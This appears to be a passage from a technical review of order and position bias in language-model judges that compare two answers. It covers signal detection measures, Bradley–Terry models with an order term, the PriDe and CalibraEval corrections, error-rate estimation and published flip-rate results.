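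Usami and colleagues count a tie as a miss when they measure how often a judge picks the better answer. Under that rule, a judge that ignores content and calls a tie on 20% of pairs has a sum of 0.80. The identity holds only if the prompt forces a choice or the researcher leaves out the ties, in which case the remaining pairs may be easier.

The key, which records the better answer in each pair, can also be wrong. Reviewers with graduate training in machine learning checked a sample of the pairs in *Tampered ML*, and Ebadian and colleagues used the reviewers' verdicts to estimate that 86% of the benchmark is valid. For most of the rejected pairs, the reviewers agreed that the edit changed the method but did not agree that it clearly made the experiment worse.

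If the key names the wrong answer on a share w of the pairs, at random, then:

measured excess = (1 − 2w) × true excess

If 10% of the keys are wrong, the example judge's accuracies fall from 90% and 60% to 85% and 55%, and its excess falls from 0.50 to 0.40. The gap between the two accuracies stays at 30 points. Random errors in the key therefore make a judge look less sensitive to content than it is, but they don't change its measured leaning.

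"Better" may also mean something narrower than a reader would assume. For part of the data used in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, GPT-4-Turbo wrote both answers to each question. Both had to be correct, but the worse one had to be unclear and poorly organised. One worse answer, for example, calculates the price of a pen correctly but explains it in heavy slang. High accuracy on these pairs shows that a judge prefers clear writing, but doesn't show whether it can spot an error.

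### Sensitivity and response bias

Psychologists have long had the same problem with people. In a two-alternative forced-choice experiment, a person sees or hears two intervals and has to say which one contains a faint signal. People often favour one of the intervals, as Landy points out in *Signal Detection Theory*, although many researchers call the design free of bias because there is no "yes" answer to favour. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) state in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that accuracy is a pure measure of ability only if the person favours neither alternative.

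Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell the signal from noise, called sensitivity, from the tendency to favour one reply, called response bias. For a pairwise judge, the better answer plays the part of the signal. The calculation needs these two rates:

H = rate of saying "first" when the better answer is first

F = rate of saying "first" when the better answer is second

In the example, H is 0.9 and F is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The function z converts each rate into a position on the standard normal curve, the point with that share of the curve to its left. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.282 and z(0.4) is −0.253. Georgeson, in *Sensitivity and Bias*, gives the formulas for sensitivity, written d′, and for response bias, written c (here the judge's criterion, not its content preference):

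d′ = (z(H) − z(F)) / √2 = (1.282 + 0.253) / 1.414 ≈ 1.09

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2 = −(1.282 − 0.253) / 2 ≈ −0.51

A judge that can't tell the answers apart has a d′ of 0. A c of 0 means the judge has no leaning, and a negative c means it leans towards "first".

The theory assumes that the judge forms a noisy impression of each answer's quality and compares the two. The number d′ is the average difference in quality, measured in units of the noise in one impression. The formula includes √2 because the comparison combines the noise of both impressions, which is √2 times as large as the noise of one. In the example, the judge's leaning means that the second answer has to look better by 0.73 units to win. Without this leaning, the judge's average accuracy would rise from 75% to 78%.

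Average accuracy understates the sensitivity of a biased observer. Georgeson gives the example of imaginary doctors who are right on 80% of X-rays with a tumour and 80% of those without, and a machine that is right on 98% of those with a tumour and 62% of those without. Both average 80%, but the machine's sensitivity is 2.36 and the doctors' is 1.68. The machine distinguishes the two kinds of X-ray better, but it reports a tumour too readily, which lowers its average accuracy.

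The same thing happens with judges. These three have the same excess over one, and the last column gives the accuracy that signal detection theory predicts without the leaning:

| Accuracy, better answer first | Accuracy, better answer second | Excess over one | d′ | c | Predicted accuracy without the leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0 | 75% |
| 90% | 60% | 0.50 | 1.09 | −0.51 | 78% |
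| 99% | 51% | 0.50 | 1.66 | −1.15 | 88% |

The third judge's predicted accuracy without position bias depends on how the bias works. If the judge follows the content on half of the pairs and picks the first answer regardless of content on nearly all the others, removing the bias leaves it guessing on those, and its accuracy stays at 75%. If the bias instead gives the first answer an advantage on every pair, removing it raises the judge's accuracy to 88%.

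A researcher can test this if the judge returns probabilities. The researcher counts a verdict as "first" only when P(A) is above a cut-off, and calculates H and F at cut-offs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. If H − F stays about the same, the habit explanation fits better. If H − F changes but a single d′ fits all the cut-offs, the handicap explanation fits better. Landy describes the same method for people, with confidence ratings instead of probabilities.

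*OSCAR* (2026), which presents a method for ranking models from judges' verdicts, calculates how ignoring position distorts estimates of a judge's sensitivity. It defines sensitivity slightly differently, as how strongly a judge's verdicts respond to differences in quality. For a judge with a true sensitivity of 1 and a position effect of 1, the estimate is only 0.528 if the analysis ignores position, but 1 if it includes position. A judge can therefore seem poor at telling which answer is better when its main fault is position bias, which a change of procedure could remove.

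The formulas assume that the noise follows a normal curve and is equally large for better and worse answers, which may not be true of a language model. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) measured language models in two kinds of task and found that the estimates of d′ differed by 1.9 on average, more than the d′ of any judge in the table, although in theory they should be comparable. It is safer to compare d′ only between judges that saw the same pairs in the same format.

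If a judge is right on every pair in one group, both z and the log-odds are infinite for that group. Stanislaw and Todorov describe the same remedy, which is to add half a reply to both the right and wrong counts.

### When the better answer always comes first

Testing a judge this way requires some pairs with the better answer first and some with it second. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) introduced CALM, a widely used set of tests for twelve biases in judges. Most of the tests add something that shouldn't matter, such as a fake citation, and count how often the verdict stays the same. When Lukassen and colleagues reused CALM's data for *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, they noticed that the better answer always came first.

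On such data, a judge that always picks the first slot has an accuracy of 100%. It also looks perfectly robust, because a fake citation never changes its verdict. Only CALM's test for position bias, which swaps the answers, would reveal the bias. Less extreme judges can be ranked in the wrong order. The judge with accuracies of 90% and 60% would score 90% and beat an unbiased judge that is right 80% of the time whichever slot holds the better answer. Averaged over both slots, the biased judge is right less often.

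Ovcharov corrects for uneven placement of the right option by subtracting the score that a model's slot preferences alone would earn. For example, Llama 3.1 8B found the right option on 29.2% of items without seeing the question, clearly above the 25% expected from guessing. But it picked A on 92% of items, and A was the right option on 29% of items. Its slot preferences alone would have earned 28.7%, so the correction leaves only 0.5 percentage points.

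For two slots, let k be the share of pairs with the better answer first, and f the share of pairs on which the judge picks the first slot:

score from slot preference = f·k + (1 − f)(1 − k)

Subtracting this from the judge's accuracy and simplifying gives:

accuracy − score from slot preference = 2k(1 − k) × (p1 + p2 − 1)

When the better answer comes first in half the pairs, k is 0.5 and the result is half the excess over one. When it comes first in 90% of pairs, the result is only 0.18 times the excess. When k is 1, as in CALM's data, the result is zero for every judge, whether it is perfect or never reads the answers.

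Lukassen and colleagues solved the problem by shuffling the answers so that the better one came first in half of the pairs. CALM's paper doesn't report whether the answers were shuffled in its experiments, so position bias may have affected its published accuracies. The risk was larger for the judges of that time. In the shuffled data, swapping the two answers changed the verdicts of two judges from 2024 on 37 and 21 more pairs per 100 than repeating the comparison in the same order did. If all those extra changes favoured the same position, always showing the better answer first would have shifted the two judges' accuracy by about 18 and 10 points.

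### Right in only one order

Ebadian and colleagues showed models pairs of research proposals, one with a planted flaw, and asked which was sounder. Each pair was judged in both orders. The proposals had a median length of about 1,050 words, and the flaw typically changed only 2% of the text. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of its verdicts, but it chose the sound proposal in both orders on only 43% of the pairs. On 871 pairs, or 47%, it was right in exactly one order. On pairs they got right in only one order, most models were usually right when the sound proposal came first.

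It would be natural to dismiss those 871 correct verdicts as luck, the result of a judge that picks the first slot and sometimes finds the better proposal there. To check this, Ebadian and colleagues gave the judge's reasoning for each correct verdict to another model, Claude Opus 4.7, with a description of the planted flaw. The reasoning counted as identifying the flaw only if it named the same part of the proposal, the same change and the same reason why the change does harm. These are the results for some of the 19 judges they audited:

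| Judge | Pairs right in exactly one order | Reasoning identified the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 871 | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 261 | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 258 | 86.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 563 | 75.7% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 532 | 73.5% |
| All 19 judges | 8,781 | 85.5% |

The rate was above 86% among the more capable judges. Almost all the other explanations pointed to the right part of the proposal but gave a different reason, and only 8 of the 8,781 mentioned no flaw. The choice of auditor made little difference. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rechecked 80 explanations that Opus 4.7 had accepted, and they accepted 73 and 79 of them, respectively.

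A judge can identify a flaw and still choose the flawed proposal when the order changes, so a flip doesn't always mean that it ignored the content. In one example, a proposal excluded failed runs from a win rate. The judge called this a "red flag" in one order and praised it in the other. Other judges identified the flaw but dismissed it as standard practice, or treated a detailed description of the flawed step as a sign of rigour. Telling two of the models that one proposal contained a flaw made them more accurate on the harder pairs, which suggests that they could often identify the flaw but gave it too little weight.

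Suppose that, in the log-odds formula, the content preference for the sound proposal is 0.5 and the order effect towards the first slot is 0.8. The log-odds of choosing the sound proposal are then 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 when it comes first and 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 when it comes second, so the verdict flips even though the content preference is the same in both orders.

The audit is weaker evidence for this than its percentages suggest. The two proposals are nearly identical, so a judge that has already settled on the first one can cite little except the edited passage to justify its choice. If the first proposal is the sound one, the judge will describe the edit as a fault. Opus 4.6's rate of 92% shows that it can explain the flaw, but not that the flaw decided its verdict. It would be more informative to audit the wrong verdicts as well and count how often the judge mentions the flaw and then excuses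 it. Ebadian and colleagues give examples of this but no count. They also mostly ran each prompt once, so some of the flips may be due to chance.

Looking only at pairs that a judge got right in both orders avoids the problem of lucky verdicts. On these pairs, several models reported lower confidence and reasoned longer when the sound proposal came second. The effect was strongest in the Claude Opus models and much weaker in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A disadvantage for the second proposal in every pair would produce this pattern, whereas a habit that decided some pairs and had no effect on the rest would not.

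## Recovering the content preference from biased verdicts

A researcher who has found an order effect still has to get a result from the verdicts. The simplest way is to adopt a rule for handling pairs whose verdict flips when the order is swapped. A statistical model can instead estimate the order effect and subtract it, sometimes even when the judge saw each pair in only one order.

### Rules for flipped pairs

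In the 200-pair example, X wins 80 pairs in both orders, Y wins 40, and the other 80 flip. Three common rules turn these counts into a win rate for X:

| Rule | Calculation | X's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the flipped pairs | 80 / 120 | 67% |
| Count a flipped pair as half a win for each answer | (80 + 40) / 200 | 60% |
| Average all 400 calls | (160 + 80) / 400 | 60% |

Averaging the verdicts from the two orders gives the same result as counting every disagreement as a draw, unless the judge can call ties. Without ties, a disagreement is always one win for X and one for Y, which averages to half a win each. If X wins in one order and ties in the other, averaging gives X three quarters of a win, while counting the disagreement as a draw gives it half.

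Dropping the flipped pairs assumes that the judge's content preference favours X on 67% of them too. This is doubtful, because an order effect overturns a weak preference more easily than a strong one, so the dropped pairs are mostly the close ones. Dropping pairs also makes judges hard to compare, because each judge flips on different pairs, so their win rates cover different questions. Counting half wins assumes that the flipped pairs favour X and Y equally often. The letters alone can't confirm either assumption. X's true share would be 40% if the content preference favoured Y on all 80 flipped pairs, and 80% if it favoured X on all of them.

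The choice of rule matters less for deciding which answer is ahead than for the size of the reported lead. Dropping the flips puts X 16.7 points above one half, with a standard error of 4.3, while counting each flip as half a win puts X 10 points above, with a standard error of 2.6. Both leads are almost four standard errors because both come from the same 80 wins against 40.

### Small differences that become ties

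Many evaluations record a flipped pair as a tie. This is safe if the aim is to avoid false winners, but it removes small differences along with the order effect.

In the earlier research-proposal example, an order effect of 0.8 outweighed a content preference of 0.5, so the pair flipped. If the judge always gives the more probable letter, the same happens on every pair with a content preference below 0.8. A new model that was better by 0.5 on every question would therefore tie on every question. A judge that picks its letter at random, in proportion to the probabilities, would choose the new model 79% of the time in the first slot and 43% in the second, and the average of 61% would show the improvement.

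Li and colleagues object to dropping inconsistent verdicts or counting them as ties, because both methods discard information about quality. Experiments by Zhao and colleagues show how large this loss can be, although their ties came from stricter instructions rather than flips. They made 100 pairs in which both answers reached the correct conclusion, but one left out or weakened a step in the supporting evidence. Two annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. The judges then saw these pairs under five prompts with increasingly firm instructions to ignore the display of sources.

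Under the fourth prompt, which put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the complete answer in 71.5% of its verdicts and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 79.0%. The rest were ties. Claude called a tie on 42 pairs and DeepSeek on 33, but humans had labeled only 5 of each judge's tied pairs as ties. Under the strictest prompt, which required ties, Claude and DeepSeek chose the complete answer in 11% to 15% of verdicts and GPT-5.5 in 2%.

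The usual safety check would have missed this, because the judges stayed at least 93% accurate under the stricter prompts on pairs with one correct and one incorrect conclusion. A rule that produces ties should therefore be tested on pairs with a small, known difference as well as on pairs with an obvious error.

Zhao and colleagues recovered most of the lost verdicts by removing the source display before judging. One call rewrote each pair of answers in a common form that kept the evidence and reasoning, and another call compared the rewritten answers. The commercial judges then chose the complete answer 97% to 100% of the time. This method cost 5.3 to 5.9 times as much as a single call. The rewriting step also recorded missing support, so part of the judging may have taken place there.

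### The Bradley–Terry model with an order term

The Bradley–Terry model turns many pairwise verdicts into one score per item. An item can be a single answer or a model that has answered many questions. If s_i and s_j are the scores of items i and j, then:

log-odds that i beats j = s_i − s_j

A score difference of 0 means a 50% chance of winning, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Only differences between scores matter, so researchers usually fix the average score at zero. They then compute the scores that make the observed verdicts most probable.

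Davidson and Beaver extended the model in 1977 to comparisons in which the order matters:

log-odds that i beats j = s_i − s_j + b, if i comes first

log-odds that i beats j = s_i − s_j − b, if i comes second

A positive b favours the first slot. In the usual layout, b is the sum of position bias and letter bias. (The scores s_i have nothing to do with the s that stood for position bias in the crossed design.)

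*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to judges and gives each judge its own b. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends such a model over average win rates as a minimum standard. It adds terms for answer length and for a judge's tendency to favor particular language models, such as itself.

The calculation is short for two items shown in both orders. In the 200-pair example, X wins 70% of comparisons from the first slot and 50% from the second, which are log-odds of 0.85 and 0. Half the sum of these log-odds is the score difference, 0.42, and half their difference is the order effect b, also 0.42. Without the order effect, X would win 60.4% of the time, almost the same as the 60% from averaging the calls. This calculation simplifies by treating all 200 questions as equally hard.

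### Averaging the orders doesn't remove b

When b is large, averaging and removing b give clearly different results. For example, if the score difference is 2 and b is 2, the better item wins with probability 0.98 (log-odds of 4) from the first slot and 0.50 (log-odds of 0) from the second.

average of the probabilities = (0.98 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.74, or log-odds of 1.05

average of the log-odds = (4 + 0) / 2 = 2, or a probability of 0.88

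Averaging the probabilities hides about half of the difference, because a probability can't exceed 1. The first slot's advantage can raise the better item's probability only slightly when that item comes first, but lowers it a lot when that item comes second.

Cai and colleagues prove that, unless the items are equally good, the averaged probability is closer to one half than the probability without the order effect, but stays on the same side of one half. Under this model, averaging therefore never gives the wrong winner, but it understates the winner's lead.

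The shrinkage isn't uniform, so a ranking fitted to the averages may not match them all. Suppose three items have scores of 4, 2 and 0, and b is 2. The log-odds of the averaged probability are 1.05 for each neighbouring pair, so they would have to be 2.10 for the top and bottom items for one set of scores to fit all three pairs. They are 2.74. When b is small, the error is slight, and the averages behave much like the original scores on a compressed scale.

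*OSCAR* gives a formula for the compression. Let D be the share of first-slot verdicts minus the share of second-slot verdicts on equally good answers. Averaging the two orders multiplies a judge's apparent response to small differences in quality by about:

1 − D²

A judge that picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time has a D of 0.8, and averaging its verdicts over both orders makes its content preference look only 36% as strong as it is. Across 15 real judges, the median averaged estimate was 93% of the estimate made with an order term, so averaging weakened the measured preference only slightly for most judges, though Llama-4-Scout's fell to 54%.

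This matters mainly for panels that give more weight to judges that respond more strongly to quality. Such panels would give a strongly biased judge too little weight, even after every pair had been swapped. On one of the four datasets in *OSCAR*, including the order term moved Mixtral-8x7B from 19th to 15th of 20 judges. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which picked the first answer in more than 99% of verdicts on swapped pairs, still showed no response to quality on held-out questions after the correction.

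The order term also improved predictions on questions left out of the fit, lowering log loss, a measure of error in predicted probabilities, by 14% to 23%. On Zheng and colleagues' 2023 benchmark of chat questions, Claude-v1 ranked above GPT-4 without the order term. Adding the term put GPT-4 first, as human votes did, and did not change the ranks of the other four models.

The averaged probability measures how often X would win if a coin flip decided the order of each pair. The probability without b measures the content preference, which is how strongly the judge would prefer X if order had no influence.

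### When one order is enough

Judging every pair in both orders always allows b to be estimated, but Cai and colleagues show that it isn't always necessary. Every item must be linked to the others by some chain of comparisons, and the comparisons must contain a suitable cycle, which is a path of comparisons that starts and ends at the same item.

We test a cycle by going around it, adding 1 whenever the item we leave came first in the comparison and subtracting 1 whenever it came second. If the total is nonzero for at least one cycle, the data are enough to separate b from the scores. The shortest such cycle is a pair shown in both orders, which has a total of 2.

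Here is a design with three items in which the judge sees each pair only once:

| First slot | Second slot | Log-odds that the first wins | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Y | s_X − s_Y + b | 1.1 |
| Y | Z | s_Y − s_Z + b | 0.9 |
| Z | X | s_Z − s_X + b | −0.5 |

The comparisons of X with Y, Y with Z, and Z with X each include the bias b once, so adding the three verdicts cancels the items' scores and leaves 3b. In the example, 1.1 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 1.5, so b is 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from each verdict shows that X is 0.6 above Y and Y is 0.4 above Z.

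Any cycle with an odd number of comparisons works, because an odd number of +1s and −1s can't add up to zero. But the presentation order affects the precision. If X had also come first against Z, the sum would be 1 instead of 3, and the standard error of b would be three times as large.

Collecting more verdicts cannot fix a design in which two new models, N1 and N2, always come first and two baselines, B1 and B2, always come second. Count +1 for each step from a model shown first to one shown second, and −1 for each step the other way. A walk from N1 to B1 to N2 to B2 and back to N1 then gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0. Every other cycle also alternates between new models and baselines, so its sum is zero too.

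Suppose the new models beat the baselines with log-odds of 0.8, or 69% of the time. They could be better by 0.8 with no order effect, or equally good with a b of 0.8. Both explanations predict the same verdicts. The design can still show whether N1 is better than N2, since both have the same order advantage over the same baselines, but not whether either improves on the baselines. The main comparisons in *Pinned and Still Unstable* have this form, with the reference answer always first.

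Reversing a single pair or comparing N1 with N2 directly repairs the design in principle, but one such comparison may give a poor estimate of b. With 100 independent verdicts in each order and win rates near 50%, the standard error of b is about 0.14, and that uncertainty carries over to every comparison between new models and baselines.

Cai and colleagues compared models with and without an order term, using five order-sensitive judges on three collections of human votes. They kept 95% of comparisons in one order and swapped the rest. The model that ignored order became much worse at predicting held-out human votes, while the models with an order term stayed stable, even after the researchers added eight artificial judges that chose purely by position.

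The condition guarantees that b can be separated from the scores, but only if the model is right. The model assumes that a judge has the same b on every pair. If b is larger for long answers, for example, the three comparisons in the cycle of X, Y and Z have different order effects, and some of the difference ends up in the scores.

The same approach doesn't work for every bias. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that comparisons alone can't separate a judge's preference for elaborate answers from the quality of those answers. Swapping two answers changes their positions but not how elaborate they are. If elaborate answers win by an extra 1 in log-odds, they may be better by 1, or the judge may favour elaboration by 1. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons made no difference. The researchers could separate the two only by using short and elaborate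 versions of the same content.

### PriDe

PriDe, by Chujie Zheng and colleagues, estimates the order effect on a small sample of questions, then corrects the verdicts on the rest without extra calls to the judge. They designed it for multiple-choice exams, but it works the same way when a judge compares two answers. It requires access to the probabilities the judge assigns to its possible replies.

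1. Choose a sample, for example 5% of the pairs, and judge each sampled pair in both orders.
2. For each letter, multiply its probabilities in the two orders and take the square root. Rescale the two results so that they add up to 1. This is the pair's prior, the probability the judge would give each letter if content had no influence.
3. Average the priors over the sample.
4. Judge each remaining pair once, divide the probability of each letter by its prior, and rescale again.

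Suppose the judge gives "A" a probability of 0.90 when X comes first and 0.50 when Y comes first. The geometric means are √(0.90 × 0.50) = 0.67 for A and √(0.10 × 0.50) = 0.22 for B, so the prior for A is 0.67/(0.67 + 0.22) = 0.75. X is A in one order and B in the other, so the effect of its content cancels out.

If the average prior is also 0.75, and the judge gives "A" a probability of 0.60 on a new pair, then:

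A: 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80

B: 0.40 / 0.25 = 1.60

corrected P(A) = 0.80 / (0.80 + 1.60) = 0.33

The verdict changes from A to B. With two answers, dividing by the prior is the same as subtracting a constant from the log-odds, here ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.1. It is also the same as choosing A only if P(A) exceeds a cut-off of 0.75.

PriDe assumes that the observed probability is a prior for the letter multiplied by a belief about the content, and that neither influences the other. Chujie Zheng and colleagues point out that the prior includes position bias as well as letter bias. PriDe also assumes that the average prior fits each pair outside the sample.

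On the paper's 20 older models, the estimated prior was stable whether it came from 2% or 20% of the questions. A prior estimated on one subject also worked on others, though accuracy fell slightly when the subjects were very different, so the paper recommends estimating it again when the material changes. Most of the answers that PriDe changed were ones the model had little confidence in, as one would expect when a cut-off moves.

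### CalibraEval

Li and colleagues designed *CalibraEval* for pairwise judges because they doubted that bias and content combine by multiplication. The method fits a curve that converts each observed P(A) into a corrected one, rather than dividing by a prior. The curve can have almost any shape but can never fall, so raising the observed P(A) never lowers the corrected one.

To fit the curve, the judge sees each sampled pair in three of the four prompts of the crossed design. Let g1 be the corrected P(A) when X comes first and is labelled A, g2 the value after an ordinary swap, and g4 the value when X is still labelled A but comes second. A judge without bias would satisfy two conditions. Its g1 and g4 would be equal, because A means X in both prompts. Its g1 and g2 would add up to 1, because A means X in one and Y in the other. The computer adjusts the curve to minimise:

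loss = (g1 + g2 − 1)² + (g1 − g4)² − λ(g1 − g2)²

Without the last term, a curve that turned every probability into 0.5 would have a loss of zero. The last term prevents this by rewarding a gap between the two orders, and λ sets the size of the reward. The first two terms determine where the curve crosses 0.5 but barely constrain its steepness, while the last term favours a steep curve. The corrected values are therefore safer to use for verdicts than as probabilities.

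Because the curve never falls, applying it to a pair judged once is also equivalent to setting a new cut-off on P(A). PriDe and *CalibraEval* may lead to different cut-offs, but neither can distinguish two pairs with the same P(A) when one has that value because answer A is better and the other has it because the order effect is strong on that pair.

### Less skew, but as many flips

Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, tested what such corrections change. They asked 41 open models the questions of 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and moved every option through every position. They then split a common bias score into two parts:

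bias score = flip rate × skew

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes with the order. The skew measures how unevenly the answers to those questions fall on the letters. In the 200-pair example, the flip rate is 80/200 = 0.40. Of the 80 flips, 75% favour the first slot, so the skew is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. Multiplying the flip rate by the skew gives 0.10, the difference between the first-slot share of 60% and one half.

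They compared PriDe with a method that uses each order together with its reverse, multiplies an option's two probabilities and picks the option with the largest product. These are the average results on benchmarks with at least three options:

| | No correction | PriDe | Order and its reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in skew | | −32% | −24% |
| Change in flip rate | | about 0 | −42% |
| Accuracy range across letters | 16.7 points | 9.6 points | 8.2 points |
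| Change in accuracy | | +0.5 points | +2.8 points |
| Change in questions always answered wrongly in the same way | | +0.3 points | +6.2 points |

(The changes in skew and flip rate are averages on a log scale, converted into percentages. The accuracy range is the gap between the best and worst letter for the correct option.)

PriDe removed much of the skew but barely reduced the number of flips, since 3.5% of questions stopped flipping and 2.7% started. The most likely reason is that the order effect differs between questions, though Ok and colleagues do not separate this variation from errors in the estimated prior.

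Removing the average bias can increase the number of flips. Suppose the content preference for X is 0.5 on two pairs, and b is 2 on the first and 0 on the second. Only the first pair flips. Subtracting the average effect of 1 leaves effects of +1 and −1, so both pairs now flip, one towards each slot.

Combining each order of the options with its reverse removed many flips, but often by settling on a wrong option. The share of questions with a stable wrong answer rose by 6.2 points, more than twice the gain in accuracy. With only two answers, the reverse order is the ordinary swap, so multiplying each answer's probabilities from the two orders gives one verdict per pair, and the flip rate is zero by construction.

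Some flips happen by chance rather than because of the order, and an order correction can't remove them. Ok and colleagues asked three closed models the same questions again without changing the order. Gpt-6.1-sol changed 1.7% of its answers on repetition and 1.6% after reordering. The corresponding figures were 6.2% and 6.7% for gpt-5.6-terra, and 16.8% and 21.0% for gpt-6-luna.

All of these results come from multiple-choice tests, and the order effect may vary differently when a judge compares two long answers. A researcher who uses PriDe with a judge can test it again by swapping the answer order in a fresh sample of pairs and counting the flips before and after the correction.

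### Estimating the error rate without an answer key

Tianyi Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, uses swapped comparisons for a different purpose, which is to estimate how often a judge is wrong when nobody knows the right answers. In the simpler version, every verdict has the same probability e of being wrong, and errors are independent. The earlier formula for chance flips then applies, with a flip rate of 2e(1 − e). For the flip rate of 40% in the 200-pair example, this gives an e of 27.6%. (A value of 72.4% fits equally well, so one has to assume that the judge is right more often than wrong.)

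Li's own method estimates the error rate from a ranking. The judge compares every text with every other in both orders. Each text's score is its wins minus its losses, and a flip counts as zero. With five texts and no errors, the scores are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. If the best text's comparison with the fourth flips, they become 3, 2, 0, −1 and −4, a total distance of 2 from the perfect scores. Li simulates this distance for many error rates and numbers of texts and chooses the rate that best fits the observed distances.

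The other version allows one error rate when the better text comes first, e1, and another when it comes second, e2. Li's scoring can't separate them with one call per order, because it counts every flip as zero regardless of which slot won. Li solves this by repeating one order more often than the other. Under the same assumptions, however, the direction of the flips is enough to estimate both rates without extra calls. First-slot flips make up (1 − e1) × e2 of all pairs, and second-slot flips make up e1 × (1 − e2). In the 200-pair example these shares are 0.30 and 0.10, which gives an e1 of 15.5% and an e2 of 35.5%.

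The method relies on weak assumptions. It assumes that the error rate is the same for close pairs and obvious ones. It also treats agreement between the two orders as evidence that the judge is right, so a judge that always prefers the longer answer would appear to make no errors. With an e of 27.6%, the formula implies that 87% of the verdicts that stay the same after the swap are right. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, only 60–69% of such verdicts matched the reference verdicts.

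The method also assumes that a true ranking exists. Li tested six models on five kinds of text, including 100 paragraphs of meaningless invented words, for which it is hard to say what would count as an error. The estimate for these paragraphs measures how far the judge departs from a consistent ranking of its own, and the estimate for real texts is best read the same way.

### Costs in calls

The table compares the cost for 1,000 pairs. PriDe and *CalibraEval* use a sample of 50 pairs here.

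| Method | Calls | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Order swap with any rule for flips | 2,000 | Nothing |
| Bradley–Terry with an order term | 1,000 to 2,000 | Several linked items and a suitable cycle, if pairs appear in one order only |
| PriDe | 50 × 2 + 950 = 1,050 | Token probabilities |
| *CalibraEval* | 50 × 3 + 950 = 1,100 | Token probabilities |
| Li's single error rate | 2,000 | Every pair within a set of texts |
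| Li's two error rates | At least 3,000 | Every pair within a set of texts |

PriDe takes many more calls when token probabilities are unavailable. Chujie Zheng and colleagues couldn't get them from GPT-3.5, so they estimated them by sampling 100 replies to each prompt. At that rate, 1,050 prompts take 105,000 calls, far more than swapping every pair would. *CalibraEval* can also take more calls than the table suggests. In their main experiment, Li and colleagues fitted the curve on the whole test set, which takes 3,000 calls for 1,000 pairs.

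Randomizing the order and fitting a Bradley–Terry model with an order term is usually the best use of a fixed budget for ranking many models, because 1,000 calls can cover 1,000 different questions instead of 500 questions twice. A decision about one particular pair requires judging it in both orders, since a single call can't show whether the verdict would flip if the order were swapped.

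## How large the order effect is, and on which pairs

Published measurements of the order effect differ widely, even for judges from the same year. In October 2026, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* reported that swapping the answers changed at most 6 of 100 verdicts beyond chance in five current language-model judges. In a benchmark Lech Mazur published in April 2026, the median model reversed its choice on 45% of pairs. The most likely explanation for most of the difference is that the two answers in each of Mazur's pairs are nearly identical.

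### Two results from 2026

Lukassen and colleagues used 439 questions from datasets made for training models, on topics from code to role play. Each question comes with a preferred and a rejected answer. These are the changed verdicts per 100 pairs, with the 95% interval of the excess:

| Judge | Changed after the swap | Changed on repetition | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41 | 4 | 37 (32 to 42) |
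| GPT-4o, version of May 2024 | 26 | 5 | 21 (17 to 25) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 | 2 | 3 (1 to 5) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7 | 4 | 3 (1 to 6) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4 | 3 | 1 (−1 to 3) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15 | 9 | 6 (2 to 10) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15 | 9 | 6 (2 to 9) |

The two older judges strongly favoured the first slot. Moving an answer from first to second place lowered its share of their verdicts by 22 to 42 points. For the five newer judges, the share moved by at most 8 points. But the intervals for Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Haiku 5.5 are wide, so these two may still have an order effect that matters.

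In Mazur's benchmark, a model compares two lightly edited versions of the same story, once in each order. The flip rate is how often the winner changes with the order, counting only pairs with a decisive result because models can decline to choose. In the April version, models picked the story shown first 63% of the time on average. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort had the highest flip rate, at 66%. In one pair, about a midnight bakery, it chose the story shown first both times.

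The benchmark's figures changed in a later version with 36 models, which gives a median flip rate of 41.3% and a first-slot share of 64.3%. Anyone quoting the benchmark should say which version they mean.

A flip rate of 41% or 45% looks alarming, but a judge that tossed a coin would flip on 50% of pairs. On two nearly identical stories, many flips may be due to chance. The first-slot share is better evidence of an order effect, because coin tosses would give 50%. A share of 64.3% means about 29 more first-slot flips than second-slot flips per 100 pairs. If about 41 pairs flip in total, roughly 35 go to the first slot and 6 to the second. (This is only approximate, since it combines a median with an average.)

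GPT-5.4's 66% is also too high for guessing. With p1 and p2 again as X's chances of winning from the first and second slot, the flip rate for independent calls is:

flip rate = 1/2 − 2(p1 − 1/2)(p2 − 1/2)

The result exceeds one half only if p1 and p2 lie on opposite sides of one half. So on many of the pairs, GPT-5.4 must have favoured X in one order and the other story when the order was reversed.

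### The same order effect on close and clear pairs

An order effect of constant strength produces very different flip rates depending on how strongly the judge prefers one answer. The table assumes an order effect of 0.8 in log-odds towards the first slot, and a judge that picks its letter at random in proportion to the probabilities:

| Content preference for X | X wins from the first slot | X wins from the second slot | Changes after the swap | Changes on repetition | Excess per 100 pairs |
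|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 31% | 57.2% | 42.8% | 14.4 |
| 1 | 86% | 55% | 46.4% | 36.9% | 9.5 |
| 2 | 94% | 77% | 26.2% | 23.2% | 3.0 |
| 4 | 99% | 96% | 4.7% | 4.6% | 0.1 |

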